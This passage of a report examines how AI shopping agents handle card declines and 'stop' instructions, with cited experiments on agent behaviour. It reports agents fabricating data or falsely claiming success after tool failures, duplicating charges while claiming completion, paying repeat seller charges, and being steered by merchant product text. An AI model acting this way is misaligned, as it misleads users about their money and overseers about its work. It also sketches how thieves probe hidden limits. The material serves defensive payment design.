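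If the user is away, Stripe recommends an email or an in-app notification. A lack of reply doesn't count as approval. In Stripe's wallet, an unanswered approval request expires after 30 minutes. Stripe's *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol* tells agents not to complete a checkout if the user's approval is pending, denied or expired.

### Stopping without giving the reason

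Stripe wants customers to see only a generic message when its own system flags possible fraud, when someone has reported the card lost or stolen, or when the payment matches the merchant's block list. A thief could switch to another card after learning that one was listed as stolen, or change an order after learning which fraud rule it had triggered.

Other companies share more. Coinflow's *Card Payment Error Codes* includes a message to the payer that their card "has been reported lost or stolen". Shopify's *New payment decline codes added to OrderTransactionErrorCode enum* introduces the code `FRAUD_SUSPECTED` and encourages developers to use the new codes to write more precise customer messages. ATXP's *What Happens When Your Agent's Card Gets Declined?* advises agents to report a fraud flag together with its code.

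Detailed decline messages help honest users, but the shop can't tell whether an agent is working for one. For this reason, AP2 treats the agent itself as "a potential attacker". When an issuer declines a payment for suspected fraud, the safest way to explain why is to contact the cardholder directly, which the issuer can already do through its banking app.

The agent doesn't need to know why the issuer declined the payment. Whether the issuer suspects fraud or knows that the card is stolen, the agent should not retry the payment and should ask the user to contact the issuer. For example, according to *See when a payment method issuer has instructed us not to retry*, the payment company Paddle uses the code `declined_not_retryable` when an issuer has forbidden a retry, and the code doesn't include the issuer's reason.

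A separate `stop` value can still help a thief guess why a payment was declined. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 declines involve suspected fraud or a lost or stolen card. If all declines look the same, a thief who receives one can infer only a 6% chance that it is one of these 60. If shops send `stop` only in these cases, the chance is 100% for a thief who receives it.

The objection is therefore correct if shops reserve `stop` for fraud. But many other declines require the user to act, including a block on foreign shops, a cancelled card and a generic refusal that the issuer hasn't explained. If shops also send `stop` for 300 of these, only 60 of 360 stops, or about 17%, involve fraud or a lost or stolen card. The thief then learns much less from a `stop`, but honest users get more interruptions.

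Other fields can undo this protection. If a shop sent `attempts_left: 0` only for stolen cards, that value would identify them. Response times can also reveal information, as Ratnawat notes for timestamps. A refusal that arrives within a few milliseconds probably came from the shop's own filter, because the bank wouldn't have had time to answer.

`refused_by` is harder to protect. A thief who learns that the merchant refused will conclude that the card still works and try another merchant. But a user who doesn't know who refused may keep calling the issuer about a decision it never made. A reasonable compromise is to name the issuer when it refused, because the cardholder can resolve the problem with it. Merchants could hide refusals by their own fraud filters if they give the user a way to contact their support staff. An agent that received no `refused_by` value could then pass on that contact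 without blaming the issuer.

Some advice about hiding fraud reasons makes the agent's mistake more likely. Dodo Payments tells merchants to hide the reason for at least one type of decline behind a generic message and ask for another card. An agent may respond with card B, as it may to the similar suggestion in Google's UCP examples.

### Naming an exceeded limit

Whether to name an exceeded limit depends on who set it. The wallet should tell the agent the user's signed $150 limit, which is safe because the agent already has it. It should not tell the shop, which doesn't have the limit and could use it to raise the price of the $139 grinder by up to $11.

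An issuer's fraud limit needs more protection, because a thief who knew that the issuer checks online purchases above $500 more closely could keep each purchase at $499. The issuer can explain the limit to the cardholder in the banking app and send the agent only `stop`.

Hiding the limit doesn't help much if the agent can try as often as it likes. By halving the range each time, an attacker can find a limit between $0 and $1,000 to within about a dollar in ten attempts, while three attempts would leave a range of $125. Capping attempts therefore protects a hidden limit better than a vague error message, provided the attacker can't reset the count.

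### How often banks and shops refuse legitimate purchases

A stop wastes the user's time and may lose the shop a sale, so it matters how often the refused buyer is honest. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* puts the global cost of false declines at $213 billion in 2025 and forecasts $297 billion by 2029. Visa, summarising a 2026 survey of online merchants, reports that false positives are still rising even though overall fraud has fallen for two years in a row.

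Estimates of how common false declines are are less reliable. Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?* repeats a claim that 11% of online transactions in the United States are false declines. But an earlier study covered by PYMNTS gives 11% as the share of online payments that fail for any reason, which would include empty accounts and mistyped card numbers. The claim Finextra repeats may be a misreading of that figure. PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* gives a lower estimate, reporting that 47% of merchants believe they reject up to 5% of legitimate orders as fraudulent.

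Estimates of the money lost also vary because they count different losses. PYMNTS puts merchants' lost revenue at about $50 billion, less than a quarter of the Datos figure. BPC's *Banks losing $160,000 a year* (2026) counts only the card fees that an average issuer loses. BPC based its figure on modelling. It also sells payment technology to banks, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

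None of these figures shows how many suspected-fraud declines are wrong, but a low error rate can still produce a large share of mistakes. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its filter rejects 80 of the fraudulent orders and 2% of the 9,900 honest ones:

9,900 × 0.02 = 198 honest orders rejected

The filter rejects 278 orders, and 198 of them (71%) come from honest buyers. With these numbers, most users who received a fraud-related stop would have done nothing wrong.

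A stop can lose the shop a sale, so stops should be easy to resolve, but the agent should not be allowed to ignore them. The shop still makes the sale if the user confirms the purchase within a minute, but it may have no way to win the customer back if nobody contacts the user. A speaker in Stripe's *Beyond checkout* contrasts an agent's declined payment with an abandoned shopping cart, after which the shop can email the customer and try again.

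### When to use a second card

According to Datos, many cardholders switch to another card after a decline without calling the bank, and that card may become the one they use most. Issuers therefore have a reason to want the user to hear about the decline. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers who have more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again.

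An agent can reasonably fall back to card B if the user has approved it for this purchase, the first payment definitely failed, and the refusal applies only to card A. Insufficient funds is the clearest case. An approved second card can also help during a long outage at card A's bank, or if the shop doesn't accept card A's network.

Suspected fraud is different because card B may belong to the same victim. If a thief has taken over the user's wallet or agent, switching cards lets the thief steal from another account. An earlier approval in the same wallet offers little protection, since the thief may have given it.

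The shop also has a financial reason to wait for confirmation. At the $20 profit assumed earlier, each grinder costs it $119. If the buyer is honest, a fallback brings in $20. If the buyer is a thief and the bank later reverses the payment, the shop loses $119. With *p* as the chance that the buyer is honest, the shop breaks even when:

20*p* = 119(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 86%

In the earlier example, only 71% of the rejected buyers were honest, so automatically accepting a second card would cost the shop about $20 per order on average. That estimate leaves out the thefts that card B's issuer would catch, so the actual loss would be smaller. Confirmation through the banking app would let the shop keep most of the honest sales without taking that risk.

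Users could avoid many unnecessary stops by deciding about a second card before the agent starts shopping. For example, a user could approve card B in the wallet for this purchase if card A has insufficient funds. The agent could then buy the grinder while the user is away, but the approval wouldn't cover a decline for suspected fraud. In AP2, the user could list both cards as allowed payment instruments, but that list can't limit card B to cases where card A lacks funds, so the wallet would have to record that condition separately.

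## Whether agents obey a stop instruction and who can enforce it

A `stop` value in a decline message has no effect unless the agent's model follows it or other software blocks the next payment. No published experiment appears to have sent agents the same card decline with and without that value and counted their further charges. The closest experiments use failed file reads, lookups and simulated services, and measure whether a model repeats a failed request, tells the user about it or wrongly reports success.

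### What models do after a failed request

Agents act through tools, which are functions a model can call, for example to look up a price or pay a shop. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) showed 21 tool failures to two small models, Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion), and asked them to choose the next step. Each model saw every failure five times in each of four versions, making 105 decisions per version.

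| What the model received | Llama 3.2: recommended step chosen | Qwen 3.5: recommended step chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The error alone | 42 | 6 |
| The error and a code for its cause | 39 | 5 |
| The error, the code and the recommended step in JSON | 95 | 39 |
| The error, the cause and the recommended step in a sentence | 105 | 30 |

Stating the next step helped both models, while the cause code helped neither. This supports giving the permitted action its own field. However, Qwen wrongly repeated the same request in 23 to 26 of the 105 decisions in every version, even when the message stated what to do instead. The recommended step was always a repair, never a stop, and the models named a step without carrying it out.

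*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested an explicit stop instruction on errors the model couldn't fix, such as a permission denial. One version gave only the error, and another added that retrying wouldn't help and that the model should tell the user. With the error alone, seven of the eight open models in the main test stopped in all 60 conversations. The eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, stopped in 2% of conversations with the error alone and 10% with the added sentence. In a follow-up, it stopped in none of 60 conversations even when told "Do not call any tool again", but in 59 of 60 when the instruction came as a new user message after the failed call.

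The placement of the stop instruction mattered for a larger model too. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when it received the error without the instruction. That fell to 2% when software replaced the failed call with the instruction, and rose to 100% when software kept the failed call and added the same instruction after it. A shop can write a clear stop instruction, but the agent's developer decides where it appears in the conversation, so the same message could work in one agent and fail in another.

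A perfect score on 60 conversations also doesn't rule out rare failures. If the conversations were a random sample, the true rate of ignored stops could still be as high as about 5% (roughly 3 ÷ 60).

Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent six small tasks that needed data from a service that always refused access with a 403. They used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with 12 runs per version.

| Result | Error alone | Error plus an instruction to stop and report |
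|---|---|---|
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 (8B) and 3.8 (32B) | 1 |
| Runs that reported the access problem | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Runs that produced a made-up data file | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

This test is the closest match to a declined purchase because it covers repeated attempts, reports and false results together. But it had only 12 runs, and the service supplied only data. The instruction also came in a new message that repeated the failed call, so its wording may not account for all of the effect.

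### False reports of success

Agents usually report more honestly after a clear refusal than after a reply that looks like a success. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents, using two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2,100 runs set up to make a tool fail. After a permission denial, 15.3% of runs ended in a false answer and 78.1% in what the paper calls honest failure, which includes runs that gave no answer. When the tool returned incomplete data without an error, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer.

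*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a typical system prompt, the model never misreported a failed lookup labelled `status: error`. When the label was `status: ok` but the tool had redacted the value, the model gave a false value or a false excuse in 45.3% of cases.

This matters for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose replies have a status at the top that shows only whether the reply has the expected format. In UCP's example of a refused order, that status is `success`, and the error comes further down. The risk is probably lower than with the misleading replies in the experiment, because UCP does include an explicit error. An agent's software could reduce the risk further by converting the reply to "not paid" before the model reads it. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers from 14.10%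 to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to declare whether the lookup had succeeded before it answered.

More recent models handle clear errors well but can still charge twice when the outcome is uncertain. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks that included billing customers through a simulated payment service. Clear errors, such as a rate limit or a lasting outage, led to duplicate actions in only 0.4% of runs. But when a request timed out but was still being processed, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. None of the simulated failures was a card decline.

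An agent can also misreport a single ordinary payment. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked "Pay" and reported that the payment was complete, although the page still showed the payment form.

### Three places to enforce a stop

A stop can take effect in the model, in the agent platform's ordinary code, or at a company that handles the payment.

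| Where | How it stops a payment | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It follows the instruction | Everything the agent does | It may misread or ignore the instruction |
| The agent platform's code | It withholds the payment tool | Every card and shop the agent uses through the platform | It has to recognise the stop |
| The wallet | It refuses to release a credential | Every card in the wallet, at any shop | It has to learn about the decline |
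| The merchant's processor or acquirer | It blocks the charge | Usually one card | It doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere |
| The network or issuer | It refuses the token or the charge | One card, at any shop | It can't rule out the user's other cards |

The platform's code is the best place to start because it can both block the payment and contact the user. After the kitchen shop's decline, it could work like this:

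1. The code reads the decline before the model does.
2. If the decline contains `stop`, or no action that the code recognises, the code marks the grinder purchase as stopped.
3. It removes the payment tool from the model's list and rejects any payment request for that purchase.
4. It reports to the user, taking the number of attempts from its own records.
5. It restores the tool only after the user has replied in the app.

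With this design, the model can misread the decline without causing another charge. The lock has to cover every payment method the agent can reach, including cards the user has saved at shops.

Two experiments support using code in this way. Li tested a guard that checks whether an uncertain action has already taken effect. If the check is inconclusive, the guard blocks a repeat and tells the agent to ask a person. With four models, the guard cut duplicates from 9% to zero when an action had succeeded but its reply was lost. It didn't help when requests were still being processed, and 68% of those runs had a duplicate. That rate fell to 7% when every action also accepted an idempotency key. The guard worked unchanged in three commercial agent programs.

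*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested a rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a shop's service agent, tried to send a credit card refund to a PayPal account. With the rule enforced in code, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Code works less well when the decline is only text on a web page. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that recognise common error messages and tested them on unseen errors. The rules gave the right guidance for 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A structured field would avoid most of this guesswork. Without one, an agent that stops by default will sometimes interrupt a user over a brief outage.

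AP2 already requires the merchant, the processor and the wallet to check mandates with ordinary code, even if they use a language model to communicate. It expects the shopping agent to use a language model, but its verification rules don't cover how the agent responds to a rejection. For example, AP2 doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that the agent waits for a rejection receipt before it presents another open mandate. The platform's developer should put that check in code too.

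### Blocking the payment outside the agent

A block enforced outside the agent's platform still works if that platform is faulty. The wallet can enforce the broadest block because it releases the credential for each card. AP2 requires the processor to send the payment receipt to the wallet as well as to the agent, so the wallet can receive notice of at least some refusals directly. It could then reject every further request for the grinder until the user approved one.

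AP2 has no standard constraint that limits the number of payment attempts, but developers can add one by defining its type, its data format and how to check it. Wallets that didn't support it would reject even the first payment, as they would with any unfamiliar constraint.

Acquirers already block some repeat charges. In Rapyd's *Response codes*, code TJ means the acquirer blocked a charge because an earlier attempt came back with the advice "Do not try again". This block prevents the retry whatever the agent or the shop's software does, whereas the network fees discussed earlier only make it more expensive.

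A TJ block has limits as a stop instruction. Rapyd's description doesn't specify how long the block lasts or whether it covers a different amount, and the advice behind it applies to one card. The code also goes to the merchant. If the merchant passed it on as `payment_failed`, an agent using Google's definition of that error would mistake the block for a technical fault. The merchant should instead report that the earlier refusal still applies.

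There also has to be a way to lift any outside block. If the user confirms the purchase in the banking app as instructed but the acquirer keeps blocking the card, the user still can't buy the grinder. The platform and the wallet can lift their own blocks when the user replies, but an acquirer has no direct contact with the user, so it would need a signal from the issuer before lifting its block.

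### When the decline message is false

The shop writes the text in a decline message, and UCP only recommends that shops provide accurate messages. A dishonest shop could falsely report that a payment had failed and ask for another payment, or tell the agent to stop for no good reason.

Models vary widely in how they respond when a seller asks them to pay twice for the same data. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models real money, in a stablecoin, to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller requested a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The payments were tiny, and none followed a decline. The authors also work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that connected the models. Still, the agents could have caught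 the repeat charges by checking their own purchase records, and a platform's code can run that check before every payment.

Merchant text can also influence an agent. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that product descriptions could lead AP2 shopping agents to buy something that didn't match the user's request, even though every signature remained valid. They quote AP2's security document, which describes preventing this kind of manipulation as "infeasible". AP2 relies instead on the user's signed limits to contain the damage.

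Putting the stop instruction in a new user message worked best in the stop experiment, where it made Llama-3.1-8B obey, but Woo and colleagues warn that copying a tool's error text into such a message gives that text more authority. If the text came from a dishonest shop, the model might follow the shop's instructions as if they were the user's. The platform can avoid this by reading only the structured fields and writing the message itself. For a stop, it could always use the same message: "The payment was refused. Do not pay again until the user replies."

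Mehan recommends that an agent's software check a server's claims against its own records and permissions before acting on them. The decision procedure proposed earlier does this for permissions, since a shop's message can't add to what the user has allowed. The platform can obey a stop without this check, because a false stop usually harms the user less than a false request to pay again.

### What a signed receipt can prove

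AP2's signed receipts solve part of this problem. Each receipt shows who refused which mandate, so a dishonest shop can't forge a refusal from the wallet or reuse one from another order.

But a signature doesn't make the contents true, since a shop can sign a false rejection as easily as a real one. The signed copy would still be evidence against the shop later. An `error_description` inside a signed receipt is still free text, so it shouldn't reach the model as an instruction.

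*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AP2's signatures don't protect the messages and tool results that shape an agent's decision before it signs a mandate. The paper also notes that AP2 doesn't define or change how networks and issuers process payments. If card A's issuer suspects fraud, a receipt from the processor can prove what the processor reported, but not what the issuer decided.

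### Who benefits from a clear stop

Unless it suspects a thief, a shop would usually rather suggest another card than send a stop instruction and risk losing the sale. Shops are therefore more likely to send a clear stop for fraud than for a bank's policy refusal. A thief would learn the most from this pattern, because a clear stop would indicate that the shop suspects fraud.

Agent platforms also gain from completed sales. UCP lets a platform attach campaign and click identifiers to a checkout, so a shop can tell which platform brought in the sale. A platform that competes on completed purchases has a reason to try card B before asking the user. But a user who finds an unexpected charge may stop trusting the agent with money, which gives the platform a reason to ask first.

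The issuer has the most to gain from a message that sends the user to the bank, because it risks losing the customer to another card. But the shop writes the message that the agent reads, and the shop may replace the issuer's code with advice to try another card.

The wallet is in a better position to enforce a stop, since it represents the user and can withhold a credential without the shop's cooperation. It is less independent of the agent when one company runs both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Wallet and its dots.

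An independent wallet could refuse access to agents that don't obey a `stop`. Chen and colleagues recommend giving each model only as much spending authority as its measured performance justifies. Before accepting an agent, a wallet could send it a few hundred simulated declines, half with a `stop` and half without, and count how often it requested payment again, falsely reported success, or reported the decline to the user. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.
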